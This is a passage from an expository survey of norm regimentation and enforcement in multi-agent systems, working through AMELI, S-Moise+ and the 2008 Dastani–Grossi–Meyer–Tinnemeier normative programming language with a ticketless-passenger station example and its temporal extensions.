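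Nothing in this procedure makes the buyer pay. Esteva and colleagues describe no sanction for a buyer who never pays, and the obligations they define have no deadline, so the buyer is never officially in breach. AMELI regiments what agents may say and where they may go, but it only records their obligations.

### S-Moise+ and the midfielder's obligation

S-Moise+, a platform by a French and Brazilian team, organises agents by roles, groups and missions, where a mission is a set of goals an agent can commit to. A program, the OrgManager, holds the current state of the organisation, and agents must ask it for any change. It rejects a request that would put too many agents in a role, give one agent incompatible roles, or commit an agent to a mission that its roles neither permit nor require. In *S-Moise+*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005) give the example of a football team whose defence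 can have only one goalkeeper, so a second agent can't take the role once it is filled.

Obligations work differently. Lucio is an agent who plays in midfield. When his team starts a planned attack down the side, his role obliges him to commit to a mission that includes running to the opponents' back line and kicking the ball into the goal area. The OrgManager can work out that he has this obligation and tell him, but it can't make him commit.

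Dastani and colleagues describe S-Moise+ as a system that allows violations but has no built-in response to them, and whose norms typically lack monitoring and sanctions. The Moise team's own account supports this, since Hübner and colleagues list the detection of violated obligations and "a sanction system" among the features they still intended to add. However, the summary by Dastani and colleagues leaves out how much S-Moise+ regiments, since its limits on roles and missions are as strict as AMELI's gates. Detecting violations would also have taken little extra work. The OrgManager already stored the missions each agent had taken on and could compute the ones the agent ought to take on, so it only had to compare the two lists.

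In the slides for *Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS* (2009), Hübner, Kitio and colleagues move the OrgManager's work into shared objects that agents can inspect. These objects still block breaches of the strict limits, and they publish any failure to meet an obligation. Agents then decide whether to treat the failure as a violation and what sanction to apply, because the team wanted to return that power to them. A later project, *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), also has agents choose and apply sanctions.

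### Why enforcement takes more norms

The Latin title of *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* means "where there is law, there is sanction". Its question is what an institution must add to a norm to make it effective, and the answer is more norms. The example comes from organ transplants in Spain:

- A substantive norm describes the behaviour the institution wants: the transplant organisation may not use racial data in allocating organs.
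- A check norm requires someone to look for violations: an inspecting authority should carry out random checks every two months.
- A reaction norm specifies the response: a hospital that has used racial data must pay a fine.

An institution can check agents at random, monitor them constantly, or rely on them to report one another. If it relies on reports, it also needs something like a tribunal to test the accusations.

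Grossi and colleagues put this in a formula. S is the set of norms to implement, Regiment(S) contains those that the institution makes unbreakable, and Enforce(X) is the set X plus the norms for checking and reacting to violations of X. Then:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

The backslash means "without". Suppose a station bans both entry without a ticket and smoking. Gates regiment the first ban, so only the smoking ban remains. Enforce adds a check norm requiring a guard to patrol the platform every hour and a reaction norm requiring the guard to fine anyone caught smoking. The resulting set contains the smoking ban and the guard's two duties. It would be empty only if the station could regiment both bans.

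But the guard may skip a patrol or let a friend off, so the guard's duties need implementing too, perhaps through a supervisor, who will also have duties. The institution can end this regress by regimenting the last level of enforcement or by leaving violations at that level unpunished. Human institutions usually do the latter. For example, a supreme court's rulings are final even when they violate a norm.

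Repeatedly applying the formula never gives the empty set as long as smoking is possible, because the smoking ban stays in the set each time. But the designer can stop once the guard cannot break its duties, because the guard then responds to every act of smoking.

Where the regress stops affects how agents behave, even if the substantive norms stay the same. Grossi and colleagues compare three ways of implementing the rules of chess. In a chess program, players can make only legal moves. With a flawless automatic referee, they can also make illegal moves. The referee always catches these, but a player might still make one to distract the opponent. With a human referee, who may miss an illegal move, a committee may have to annul mishandled games, and the committee can fail too. Players then have a reason to care whether an opponent is trustworthy, which doesn't matter in the chess program.

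Grossi and colleagues think one level of enforcement is enough for software. The designer of the institution also programs its referees, so they can be expected to do their duty, whereas a police officer has private goals. They acknowledge that this would change if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, by Fornara and Colombetti, similarly lets the system itself carry out sanctions, as a special agent that makes no decisions of its own. Grossi and colleagues believe no designer would accept a norm whose violation had no consequences, but Fornara and Colombetti let the designer leave some violations unpunished.

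It is safer to assume that an enforcement program will respond to the violations it detects than that it will detect every violation. The program will issue every fine its rules require, but it can't respond to a violation that doesn't appear in its data.

### From an abstract norm to a runnable check

In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues set out to add enforcement to AMELI using two types of rule. An integrity constraint describes a situation that should not occur, and the institution records a violation, written ⊥, whenever it does. A dialogical constraint specifies how an enforcing agent must respond. In their example, if any agent smokes in a scene, an enforcer must afterwards reduce that agent's credit by 50.

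The translation from norms to integrity constraints is largely mechanical once the norm mentions specific messages:

| Norm | Condition for a violation |
|---|---|
| Forbidden to send message *i* | The agent has sent *i* |
| Forbidden to send *i* if C holds | C holds and the agent has sent *i* |
| Obliged to send *i* if C holds | C holds and the agent has not sent *i* |
| Forbidden to send *i* before time D | The agent has sent *i* before D |
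| Obliged to send *i* before time D | The agent has not sent *i* before D |

Permissions need no entry, since nobody can violate them. Like the rule about the library book, the two conditions for obligations need a clause requiring that the time for acting has run out.

The harder step is translating the words of a norm into specific messages. An auction house may require participants to identify themselves, but "identify" is not a message an agent can send. Aldewereld and colleagues use a counts-as rule, under which giving the manager a certificate, which the manager then checks, counts as identifying oneself. Another auction house could keep the same norm but use a different rule.

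Interpreting a norm is not always enough to enforce it. If the winner of an auction fails to pay, the institution can easily detect it, but the winner may have disconnected, leaving nobody to punish. Aldewereld and colleagues suggest replacing this norm with two that are easy to enforce. Every agent must pay a deposit on entry, and the institution must return it when the agent leaves or use it to pay for the goods if the agent defaults.

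Counts-as rules play only a small part in this method because they define the vocabulary but don't identify violations. In the smoking example, the enforcer's rule links the penalty directly to smoking and doesn't use the recorded ⊥, which on its own doesn't show who did what. The method therefore needs more rules than it would if penalties were attached to "violation".

### Choosing between gates and fines

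The main advantage of regimentation is certainty. Agents cannot violate a regimented norm, whatever their goals, so the designer doesn't need to know those goals, detect violations or collect fines. Grossi and colleagues accept that regimentation produces the highest level of trust. It is most valuable when a single violation would do damage that no sanction could repair.

An institution can prevent violations only if it controls every relevant action. AMELI has this control because its agents act only by sending messages through governors. S-Moise+ limits who may talk to whom, but an agent that bypasses the standard interface escapes those limits. Physical actions are even harder to control. Fornara and Colombetti observe that an institution can declare a sale void but can't bring a destroyed object back into existence. It also can't void an action that another institution has authorised.

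Obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions, because blocking actions doesn't make anybody act. The system has to perform the required action itself, which doesn't always work. In a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone buys, the auctioneer must keep announcing lower prices but may choose how much lower. If the system announced the prices instead, it would have to make that choice for the auctioneer.

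Regimentation also removes discretion. King gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Nobody can write every such exception into the rules beforehand. Regimentation can also slow ordinary business. If couriers had to wait while customers opened their parcels and confirmed the contents, nobody would end up with damaged goods, but every delivery would take longer and the customer would always have to be at home.

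Enforcement avoids these drawbacks and leaves room for behaviour that the designer didn't foresee. If agents can break the rules, their records also show which of them usually comply, and an institution can use those reputations to decide, for instance, who may enter a chess tournament. Some violations may leave all the participants better off, as Fornara and Colombetti point out, but a self-interested agent will violate a norm when it benefits from doing so, whether or not others do.

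Enforcement depends on observation and on a penalty that matters to the agent. A fine has little effect on an agent with an unlimited budget, and a ban has little effect on one that already has what it wanted. Probation works on people partly because it appeals to their conscience, but most software agents would not treat it as a warning. Simple agents don't recognise sanctions as sanctions, only as consequences of certain actions. According to Grossi and colleagues, agents that understand norms may be harder to deter, because they have probably accounted for the sanction before deciding to break the rule. The exception is an agent programmed to prefer compliance for its own sake, but an institution can't inspect agents to find out which ones are.

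An institution can combine the two methods, and Grossi and colleagues expect most designers to regiment a few norms and enforce the rest. Designers then need a way to mark which norms are regimented. The Utrecht language uses a reserved fact, viol⊥, for this. The program blocks any action that would make viol⊥ true, while other violations can occur and lead to sanctions.

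## A programming language built on counts-as and sanction rules (2008)

Mehdi Dastani, Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Nick Tinnemeier held that agents in AMELI could never violate norms, while S-Moise+ allowed violations but had no built-in response to them. They attributed both shortcomings to the lack of a computational model of norms with an operational semantics, which defines a programming language by the exact steps through which a running program may change state. They presented a language to fill this gap at a workshop in Sydney in September 2008.

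The language has a short grammar and a single rule for what happens when an agent acts, which covers detection, blocking and punishment. The interpreter was unfinished in 2008, so the language existed only as a definition. A later relative, described in SourceForge's *2OPL*, has much the same parts and runs on a Prolog-based interpreter. But the 2008 definition is precise enough to run a small program by hand, and doing so reveals some behaviour that a designer would probably not expect.

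### The parts of a program

The example is a simulated underground station where passengers should buy a ticket before going on to the platform. Nobody checks tickets on the way in, to avoid queues.

| Part | What it contains | In the station program |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Each agent's name, the file with its code, and the number of copies | One passenger |
| Facts | The brute facts at the start | not at platform, not in train, not ticket |
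| Effects | What each action requires and what it changes | See the next table |
| Counts-as rules | Rules for deriving institutional facts | {at platform, not ticket} ⇒ {viol1}; {in train, not ticket} ⇒ {viol⊥} |
| Sanction rules | Responses to institutional facts | {viol1} ⇒ {fined10} |

All the facts inside a pair of braces must hold for the rule to apply. The passenger can perform three actions:

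| Action | Required facts | Resulting facts |
|---|---|---|
| enter | not at platform | at platform |
| buy ticket | not ticket | ticket |
| embark | at platform, not in train | not at platform, in train |

The results list only what changes. Entering leaves the passenger's ticket as it was, so the entry for "enter" doesn't mention tickets.

Being on the platform without a ticket is a violation that the organisation tolerates and fines. Being on the train without one leads to viol⊥, so the organisation never allows it. The designer could treat the second offence more leniently by replacing viol⊥ with an ordinary label, such as viol2, and adding a sanction rule for it. *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer) does this in an extended version of the language, where the fine is 10 credits for the platform and 50 for the train.

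The designer could also keep ticketless passengers off the train without viol⊥, by adding "ticket" to the facts that "embark" requires, and the result in this program would be the same. But if there were five ways of getting on a train, the designer would have to change all five, whereas the rule with viol⊥ covers any action that would put a passenger on the train without a ticket. The rule also keeps the norm separate from the description of what actions do.

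### Two vocabularies

The grammar takes brute facts and institutional facts from two lists with no entry in common. Which list a fact belongs to determines where a program may use it:

- The initial facts and the effects of actions contain only brute facts.
- A counts-as rule may have facts of both kinds in its condition, but its conclusion is always institutional.
- A sanction rule has only institutional facts in its condition and only brute facts in its conclusion.

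As a result, no agent can directly create or delete a violation. It can only change the brute facts on which the violation depends.

Mixed conditions allow one violation to contribute to another. In an example from *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009), a driver breaks the traffic law by speeding. That violation, together with the brute fact that the driver hasn't paid the fine in time, counts as a further violation.

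Sanction rules can't test brute facts, so the counts-as rules have to make every distinction that affects a penalty. Suppose children should pay a smaller fine than adults. Because being a child is a brute fact, the designer has to add a counts-as rule that derives a separate violation for children and attach the smaller fine to that violation.

This conflicts with one of three restrictions on sets of counts-as rules. The set must be finite. Each condition must have exactly one conclusion, so the designer puts everything that follows from a condition into one rule. Two rules may have contradictory conclusions only if their conditions also contradict each other.

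A child without a ticket still meets the condition for viol1 and would get both fines. The designer can't fix this by adding {child} ⇒ {not viol1}, because both rules would apply to a child on the platform without a ticket, and their conclusions contradict each other. Instead, the designer has to change the original condition to {at platform, not ticket, not child}. Boella and van der Torre's ranking would have let the new rule override the old one, but here the designer must write every exception into the rule it limits.

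### What happens when an agent acts

The organisation applies its rules by computing a closure, which means repeating the following calculation until nothing changes. For a set of facts X:

Cl₀(X) = X plus the conclusions of all rules that apply to X

Clₙ₊₁(X) = Clₙ(X) plus the conclusions of all rules that apply to Clₙ(X)

For the speeding driver, the brute facts are "speeding" and "fine unpaid", and the rules are {speeding} ⇒ {viol-speed} and {viol-speed, fine unpaid} ⇒ {viol-late}. Cl₀ adds viol-speed. The second rule now applies, so Cl₁ adds viol-late. Cl₂ is the same as Cl₁, so the calculation stops.

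The repeated application of counts-as rules always ends in the 2008 language, because a finite set of rules has only finitely many conclusions to add. Aştefănoaei and colleagues extend the language with variables, and the process may then never end. For example, if a rule makes any violation x count as the violation of having committed x, applying it to its own conclusions would produce longer and longer descriptions for ever. They suggest either limiting how deeply facts may be nested or requiring every counts-as rule to have at least one brute fact in its condition and the same variables on both sides.

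Now suppose an agent tries to perform an action whose required facts hold. Let B be the current brute facts and E the action's results. The organisation proceeds as follows:

1. It updates the brute facts. B′ is B plus E, minus the opposite of everything in E. When the passenger enters, "at platform" replaces "not at platform".
2. It closes B′ under the counts-as rules and removes the brute facts from the result. What remains is I′, the new set of institutional facts.
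3. If viol⊥ follows from I′, it stops. The action doesn't take place, and both the agent and the environment stay as they were.
4. It closes I′ under the sanction rules and removes the institutional facts. What remains is S, the set of sanctions.
5. It adds S to B′. If the result contains a contradiction, the action doesn't take place. Otherwise the new state has the brute facts B′ plus S and the institutional facts I′.

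All five operations form one step, so no other agent can act between the offence and the fine. One sanction also cannot trigger another within the step, because sanctions are brute facts and only institutional facts trigger sanction rules.

If the counts-as rules produce a contradiction, the organisation also stops at operation 3, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including viol⊥. The restrictions on rule sets don't exclude every such case. They cover conflicts between the conclusions of rules, but not conflicts between conclusions and conditions, so a rule such as {p} ⇒ {not p}, where p is an institutional fact, is allowed. Such a faulty rule makes certain actions impossible without any error message, so it looks like a very strict norm.

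The organisation computes I′ from the brute facts each time, without using the previous institutional facts. A violation therefore lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

### A passenger without a ticket

The following table shows a passenger who enters without a ticket, tries to board, buys a ticket and tries again.

| Action | Brute facts afterwards | Institutional facts afterwards |
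|---|---|---|
| (start) | not at platform, not in train, not ticket | none |
| enter | at platform, not in train, not ticket, fined10 | viol1 |
| embark | no change | no change |
| buy ticket | at platform, not in train, ticket, fined10 | none |
| embark | not at platform, in train, ticket, fined10 | none |

When the passenger enters, the update gives "at platform" and "not ticket", which together count as viol1. There is no viol⊥, so the organisation then applies the sanction rules and adds fined10.

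The passenger's first attempt to board meets the requirements of "embark", so the organisation calculates the result, in which the passenger would be in the train without a ticket. Because the organisation derives viol⊥ from this result, it discards it and the passenger remains on the platform.

Buying a ticket replaces "not ticket" with "ticket". The condition for viol1 no longer holds, so the violation disappears from the institutional facts. The fine stays, because brute facts carry over from one state to the next and no action in the program removes it, and it is now the only evidence of the violation. The second attempt to board succeeds.

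A passenger who buys a ticket before entering commits no violation and gets no fine. One programmed only to "enter" and then "embark" would wait at the train door indefinitely, because the transition rule doesn't include a message telling the agent that the organisation has refused an action, whereas AMELI's governors do send such messages. Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer later added a way to return information to the agent, such as whether it succeeded in picking something up, in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*.

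Institutional facts don't persist in this language, so it can't store the result of an auction bid as the logic of Herzig and colleagues does. The bid would lapse when the bidder lowered their hand. Only sanction rules can give a judgement a lasting effect. A rule of the form {bid} ⇒ {offer standing} would preserve the bid's effect as a brute fact, and it has the form of a sanction rule although it doesn't punish anyone.

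### When a fine has no effect and when it blocks

Suppose the designer adds an action "leave", which takes the passenger off the platform. The passenger enters without a ticket, leaves and enters again. The second entry also produces viol1, and the organisation again adds fined10. But facts form a set, so adding fined10 a second time changes nothing. After the first fine, the passenger can enter without a ticket any number of times and receive no further fine.

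This prevents a second fine for the same offence when the passenger merely waits on the platform, but only by treating all offences of the same kind as one.

A rule that fines repeat offenders more heavily needs brute facts showing that the passenger left the platform between offences, so "leave" must also record a departure. Suppose the rule were just {at platform, not ticket, fined10} ⇒ {viol2}, with a larger fine for viol2. Its condition would already hold once the passenger had received the first fine, so the next action of any kind, even waiting, would bring the larger fine.

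More surprisingly, operation 5 can produce regimentation where the designer wanted enforcement. The station program begins with a list of things that are not the case, and a careful programmer might well add "not fined10", which is true at the start. When the passenger tries to enter without a ticket, the organisation derives viol1 and then the sanction fined10. This sanction contradicts "not fined10", so the entry is blocked instead of punished.

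The cause is that the organisation treats sanctions differently from the results of actions. An action's results replace whatever they contradict, while sanctions are simply added. A sanction therefore can't take away anything that the brute facts record:

- A rule that removes offenders from the platform, {viol1} ⇒ {not at platform}, would contradict "at platform". The organisation would prevent passengers from entering without a ticket instead of removing them afterwards.
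- A fine can't reduce a recorded balance from 50 credits to 40. The fact fined10 can only note that a fine is due, and something else has to collect the money.

Even an action for paying the fine, which would require fined10 and result in "not fined10", causes problems. If the passenger tries to pay while still on the platform without a ticket, the organisation derives viol1 again, and the resulting fined10 contradicts the payment, so the passenger can't pay. After buying a ticket the passenger can pay, but "not fined10" is then among the facts. If the ticket later ran out, the passenger couldn't enter without a new one, because the fine would contradict that fact.

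Tinnemeier and colleagues correct this by having sanctions replace the facts they contradict, as actions do, so that a penalty can take something away. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, agents at a dining table must pick up their chopsticks in a prescribed order, and the organisation removes the food of any agent that doesn't. Under the 2008 rule, an agent with food on its plate could not have picked up the wrong chopstick, because the sanction would have contradicted the fact that it had food.

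Leaving facts out is also risky, because in the 2008 definition a missing fact is neither true nor false. If the programmer forgets to include "not ticket" at the start, neither counts-as rule applies, so the passenger can enter without triggering a violation and board the train. The passenger also can't buy a ticket, since this requires "not ticket". So the programmer has to list every negative fact that a rule or action tests, but leave out any that a sanction might contradict.

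The protection that viol⊥ provides also has a gap. Dastani and colleagues correctly point out that if the initial institutional facts don't include the label viol⊥, no later state will. But the organisation checks for viol⊥ before it adds the sanctions, and the sanctions may create a situation that the rules forbid. Suppose the sanction for viol1 is to lock the exit, and there is a safety rule {at platform, exit locked} ⇒ {viol⊥}. A passenger who enters without a ticket is then locked in on the platform, which the safety rule was supposed to prevent.

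The organisation detects this only when the passenger next tries to act. Buying a ticket would leave the passenger on the platform with the exit locked, so viol⊥ follows and the organisation prevents the purchase. It also prevents the passenger from boarding, because the passenger still has no ticket. Every action in the program is now impossible. Tinnemeier and colleagues moved the check for viol⊥ to after the sanctions, but this makes no difference in such a case because they don't reapply the counts-as rules before the check.

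### What the organisation must observe and control

These results assume that the organisation observes every external action, meaning every action that affects the shared environment. The introduction to the 2008 paper refers only to detecting "all or some" violations, but in the formal definition the organisation registers every external action an agent performs, so it detects every violation that a counts-as rule covers.

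A designer could represent imperfect detection in the program. An inspector agent could have an "inspect" action that records the passenger as seen, and the rule for viol1 could require that fact. Passengers whom nobody inspects would then go unpunished, even though the organisation would still observe every action.

Dastani and colleagues limit the language to norms about how things ought to be and leave norms about what agents ought to do for later, so the rules apply only to states. If shouting on the platform changes none of the brute facts, no rule can prohibit it, even though the organisation observes the shout. To prohibit shouting, the designer would have to make it produce a brute fact, such as "noise on platform".

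Another assumption is that the organisation determines the effects of actions. The station exists only as entries in the organisation's record, so the organisation can prevent a passenger from boarding by leaving those entries unchanged. Tinnemeier and colleagues compare this to an operating system that disables certain operations for users without the right permissions. Users can still try the operation, but it has no effect. A program that supervised a real station would need a physical gate to prevent boarding.

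The organisation also has no information about actions beyond what the programmer has written. In the example, "enter" requires only that the passenger is not at the platform. A passenger who has boarded the train meets this condition, and can therefore "enter" again and be on the platform and in the train at once. No norm forbids this, and the facts don't contradict each other, because the program doesn't specify that a person can't be in two places.

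The definition doesn't cover changes that no agent causes. Dastani and colleagues mention that an environment may have its own dynamics, such as a clock, but they define steps only for agents' actions. If a ticket expired during a journey, the passenger would be on the train without a ticket, and the organisation would have had no action to block. As with the locked exit, it would then block every action that didn't correct the situation.

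The system is also closed. The programmer lists the agents at the start, so none can join later. The programmer needs access to a runnable copy of each agent's program, but doesn't need to know what is inside it or what language it uses. The facts in the 2008 version don't distinguish one agent from another. With two passengers, a ticket bought by one would serve for both, unless the designer wrote separate facts and rules for each. Aştefănoaei and colleagues solve this with variables, so that ticket(X) belongs to a particular passenger X.

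The agents also don't need to know the norms. This makes the organisation compatible with any agent, but it weakens the deterrent. A passenger whose code doesn't connect entering with being fined has no reason to buy a ticket first. In the station program, fined10 has no further consequences, because it doesn't appear in any of the actions or counts-as rules. A rule such as {in train, fined10} ⇒ {viol⊥} would make the fine matter by keeping fined passengers off the train.

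Finally, sanctions follow violations automatically. Dastani and colleagues note that in human societies, people such as police officers usually impose sanctions. They compare their own system to automatic traffic control and explain that they are specifying computational systems and do not aim at "mimicking human institutions". They add that automatic sanctions are not an essential limitation of the approach and mention policing agents as a possible extension.

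This is a good answer about sanctions. A program has no reason to reproduce the police officer who lets a friend off, and Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum had already argued that software needs only one level of enforcement. The answer is less convincing as a defence of full observation, because a computer with an unreliable sensor will miss some offences, just as human institutions do. Full observation is a reasonable assumption for a simulated station or a conference database, where every action goes through the program, but not for robots on a real platform.

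### Counts-as without a context

Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C", but the rules in the 2008 language leave out the context. The omission was almost certainly deliberate, since Grossi was one of the language's four designers. The paper cites his thesis for the view that counts-as rules can have "a rather classical logical behavior", and on this basis implements them as simple rules.

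In Grossi's logic, a context is the set of situations that agree with a code, and a formula can state what holds inside that set, outside it or everywhere. The program, by contrast, has one list of counts-as rules that applies in every state, so the whole program is the context and no rule can refer to it. If a bicycle is a vehicle for the city police but not for an insurance company, the designer needs either two programs or two labels, such as "police vehicle" and "insured vehicle".

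The language can't express the difference between Grossi's three readings of counts-as because it has no situations outside the context. A program can label a particular bicycle as a vehicle, but it can't conclude that bicycles in general count as vehicles, or determine whether that is because of the code or would be true under any code. The set of labels also doesn't record which rule added each label.

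The rules also work in one direction only. In Grossi's logic, if being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation, then a passenger who is on the platform and not in violation must have a ticket. The program can't make this inference, but it usually doesn't need to, because the brute facts already record whether there is a ticket. If no rule derives viol1, that fact is absent, but the program doesn't add "not viol1". A designer who wants to reward honest passengers has to add a rule such as {at platform, ticket} ⇒ {not viol1}, which resembles Grossi's strong permission.

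The language leaves out the context and also avoids some of the puzzles. A brute fact can't count as itself, because the conclusion of a counts-as rule must be institutional. The inference about Nixon and the wedding can't arise either, because a conclusion is a list of facts and can't contain "or". But extra facts never stop a rule from applying, so a museum bicycle still counts as a vehicle unless the rule excludes it.

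The loss is small for a single institution whose code never changes, because every judgement is made under that code and writing "in this station" after each rule would add nothing. The loss matters more when the same behaviour should have a different status in different circumstances. Aştefănoaei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counts-as rules and sanctions usually depend on context. They suggest extending the language with rules whose conclusions can be withdrawn given further facts.

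Suppose the station has to let everyone on to the platform during a fire alarm. With explicit contexts, the designer could write one set of rules for normal operation and another for emergencies. In the 2008 language, the designer has to add "not alarm" to the condition of every rule that an emergency should suspend, and also to the initial facts, because otherwise those rules would never apply, even when there is no alarm.

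## Judging histories and roles, and deciding when to check (2008–2009)

In the 2008 language, the organisation applies its rules after every action, and each rule can test only the resulting state. A railway might want to treat a first offence more leniently than a second, or have different rules for staff and passengers. It might also prefer to check tickets occasionally instead of after every action. Tinnemeier and colleagues extended the language so that rules could refer to past states, roles and individual actions. Aştefănoaei and colleagues kept the simpler rules and studied what happens if the organisation applies them at other times.

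### Good, ugly and bad

Tinnemeier and colleagues distinguish three verdicts. A situation can be good (desirable), ugly (undesirable but tolerated) or bad (so undesirable that the organisation never allows it). Only bad situations have a reserved label, viol⊥. The designer chooses all other labels, and a sanction can be a reward as well as a punishment. For the station, a designer could write:

| Verdict | Counts-as rule | Sanction rule |
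|---|---|---|
| Good | {in train, ticket} ⇒ {honest} | {honest} ⇒ {discount} |
| Ugly | {at platform, not ticket} ⇒ {viol-platform} | {viol-platform} ⇒ {fined10} |
| Bad | {in train, not ticket} ⇒ {viol⊥} | none needed |

The discount, like a fine, is a brute fact, so it remains after the verdict no longer holds. A passenger who travelled honestly once would keep the discount until something else removed it.

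The extended language uses the same kind of update for actions, verdicts and sanctions:

B ⊕ X = X ∪ (B \ X̄)

B is the current set of facts, X is the set of new facts, and X̄ contains the opposite of everything in X. The organisation removes from B any facts that are in X̄ and then adds X. For example, if B is {at platform, not ticket} and the sanction is {not at platform}, the update removes "at platform" and produces {not at platform, not ticket}. This keeps the state consistent as long as the new facts agree with one another. If one sanction in X opened a gate and another closed it, both facts would end up in B, so the designer still has to ensure that conflicting sanctions are not applied in the same update.

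### Rules about the past

The extended organisation stores its whole history, a finite list of states from the start of the program to the present. Counts-as rules can describe this history in linear temporal logic, a logic for sequences of states:

| Formula | When it holds at a given state |
|---|---|
| X φ | There is a next state, and φ holds in it |
| F φ | φ holds in this state or a later one |
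| G φ | φ holds in this state and all later ones |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds in this state or a later one, and φ holds in every state before that |

Logicians usually apply these operators to possible futures. Here the organisation evaluates each formula from the first state in the list, which ends at the present, so F φ means that φ has held at some point so far.

Most norms concern only the present, so Tinnemeier and colleagues define now(φ) as F(φ ∧ X⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction. They intend X⊥ to be true only in the last state, which has no next state. But their definition of X requires a next state, so X⊥ is never true and, as printed, no rule containing "now" could ever apply. Dropping this requirement would fix "now", but their rule about repeat offenders would then apply to first offences too. The simplest solution is to add a separate marker, *last*, that is true only in the last state.

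With the history available, a norm can cover a period. Suppose passengers no longer need a ticket to board but must buy one during the journey:

F(in train ∧ (not ticket U (not in train ∧ *last*))) ⇒ viol-train

The condition holds if the passenger was on the train at some point, had no ticket from then on, and is now off it, so the organisation detects the violation when the passenger gets off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* distinguishes "goal norms", which depend only on the states an action ends in, from "process norms", which also cover the states it passes through. The 2008 rules resemble goal norms, and the ticket rule is closer to a process norm.

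### Tolerating one journey without a ticket

Tinnemeier and colleagues combine enforcement and regimentation in a single policy. A passenger who travels without a ticket pays a fine of 50 credits the first time, and the organisation prevents a second such journey. The fine depends on a rule under which being in the train without a ticket now counts as viol-train. The ban needs one more rule:

F(viol-train ∧ X F(in train ∧ not ticket)) ⇒ viol⊥

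So viol⊥ follows if the history contains a viol-train and, in some later state, the passenger is on the train without a ticket. Without the X, the first offence would satisfy both parts of the condition at once, and the organisation would block that journey too.

Suppose the program also has an action "alight", which returns the passenger to the platform:

| Action | Resulting situation | Verdict | Response |
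|---|---|---|---|
| embark | in train, not ticket | viol-train | fine of 50 |
| alight | at platform, not ticket | viol-platform | fine of 10 |
| embark | in train, not ticket | viol-train, viol⊥ | organisation blocks the action |

Tinnemeier and colleagues compare the rule to a gate in front of the train that stays closed on the second attempt to board. A passenger who has since bought a ticket can board as usual.

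The rule works in this run only because the passenger alights straight after embarking. X guarantees a later state but not a later journey. If the passenger simply waits on the train, the next state also has them in the train without a ticket, after an earlier viol-train, so the organisation blocks the waiting. It also blocks the actions of every other agent, since these would produce a new state with the same passenger still on the train. Nothing else can happen in the station until that passenger buys a ticket or gets off. To fix this, the condition has to include the time between the journeys:

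F(viol-train ∧ F(not in train ∧ F(in train ∧ not ticket))) ⇒ viol⊥

Storing and searching a growing history also takes memory and time, and Tinnemeier and colleagues leave the computational cost for later work.

### Roles and the latest action

Rules can refer to an agent's role and its latest action through two special kinds of fact. The fact rea(i, author) means that agent i has enacted, or taken on, the role of author. It is an institutional fact, but unlike a violation, it stays in the record until the agent gives up the role. The fact done(i, register) means that the latest action was agent i registering. The organisation deletes it when the next action takes place.

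With "done", a rule can prohibit an action that changes nothing else, such as shouting on the platform. Messages between agents count as actions, so rules can also govern what agents say, as AMELI's rules did.

In an example about a conference, authors may still register late, but at a price:

now(rea(i, author) ∧ registration closed ∧ done(i, register)) ⇒ viol-reg

The sanction could be a higher entrance fee. For everyone else, registering late leads to viol⊥, so the organisation blocks it. The agent's role thus determines whether the same behaviour is subject to enforcement or regimentation.

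The language has two kinds of "not". One requires the record to contain the negative fact, and the other only requires the positive fact to be missing. Tinnemeier and colleagues use the first kind in the rule for non-authors, but the organisation doesn't keep negative facts about roles from one action to the next, so the rule should test whether the role is missing. There is also a loophole, because taking on a role has no preconditions. A latecomer could become an "author", register and pay the higher fee, unless a further rule restricted who may be an author.

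Rules can also make roles incompatible, as in S-Moise+. If being a reviewer and an author at the same time leads to viol⊥, the organisation blocks any attempt to take on the second role. An agent could still review papers, give up that role and then become an author. To prevent this, the designer can use the condition F rea(i, reviewer) ∧ F rea(i, author), which covers any agent that has held both roles, even at different times.

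### Four schedules

Tinnemeier and colleagues still check after every action. Aştefănoaei and colleagues treat this as one of several choices and describe each as a pattern of steps. In the table, A is an agent's action, C applies the counts-as rules and S applies the sanction rules. A star means the part before it can repeat.

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| (A(CS)\*)\* | After each action, C and S alternate until nothing new follows |
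| (ACS)\* | After each action, C runs once and then S runs once |
| ((AC)\*S)\* | C runs after each action, but S runs separately, at some later time |
| (A\*C\*S\*)\* | Actions, judgements and sanctions all run separately |

The 2008 language follows (ACS)\*. The pattern ((AC)\*S)\* works like a speed camera, which records each offence immediately, and the fine arrives later. In all four schedules, the check for viol⊥ is part of the action step, so a looser schedule weakens enforcement but not regimentation.

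### A fine that causes another violation

For Aştefănoaei and colleagues, enforcing a norm means that every violation eventually leads to its sanction. (ACS)\* does not guarantee this, even though it checks after every action. In their counterexample, a driver goes through a red light, and the organisation automatically takes the fine from the driver's bank account. This pushes the account below the bank's limit, which violates the bank's rules. The bank's sanction is to blacklist the customer and charge a fee.

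| Step | (ACS)\* | (A(CS)\*)\* |
|---|---|---|
| A | driver runs the light | driver runs the light |
| C | traffic violation | traffic violation |
| S | fine overdraws the account | fine overdraws the account |
| C | – | bank violation |
| S | – | driver blacklisted and charged a fee |

Under (ACS)\*, the counts-as rules have already run by the time the account is overdrawn, so the violation goes unnoticed in that step. Aştefănoaei and colleagues conclude that the bank's sanction can never apply, and Aştefănoaei (2011) repeats the claim in *An Executable Theory of Multi-Agent Systems Refinement*. This is too strong, because the debt carries over and the organisation will detect it after the next action by any agent, as with the locked exit. The driver escapes the sanction only if that action clears the debt or nobody acts again, but either case shows that the basic rule doesn't guarantee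 enforcement.

Aştefănoaei and colleagues regard such cases as peculiar and hard to program, although it isn't unusual for someone to be unable to afford a fine. Their repaired rule, (A(CS)\*)\*, alternates between verdicts and sanctions within the same step. It keeps brute and institutional facts in separate sets, since applying all the rules to a single set would mix them up.

### When the checking never stops

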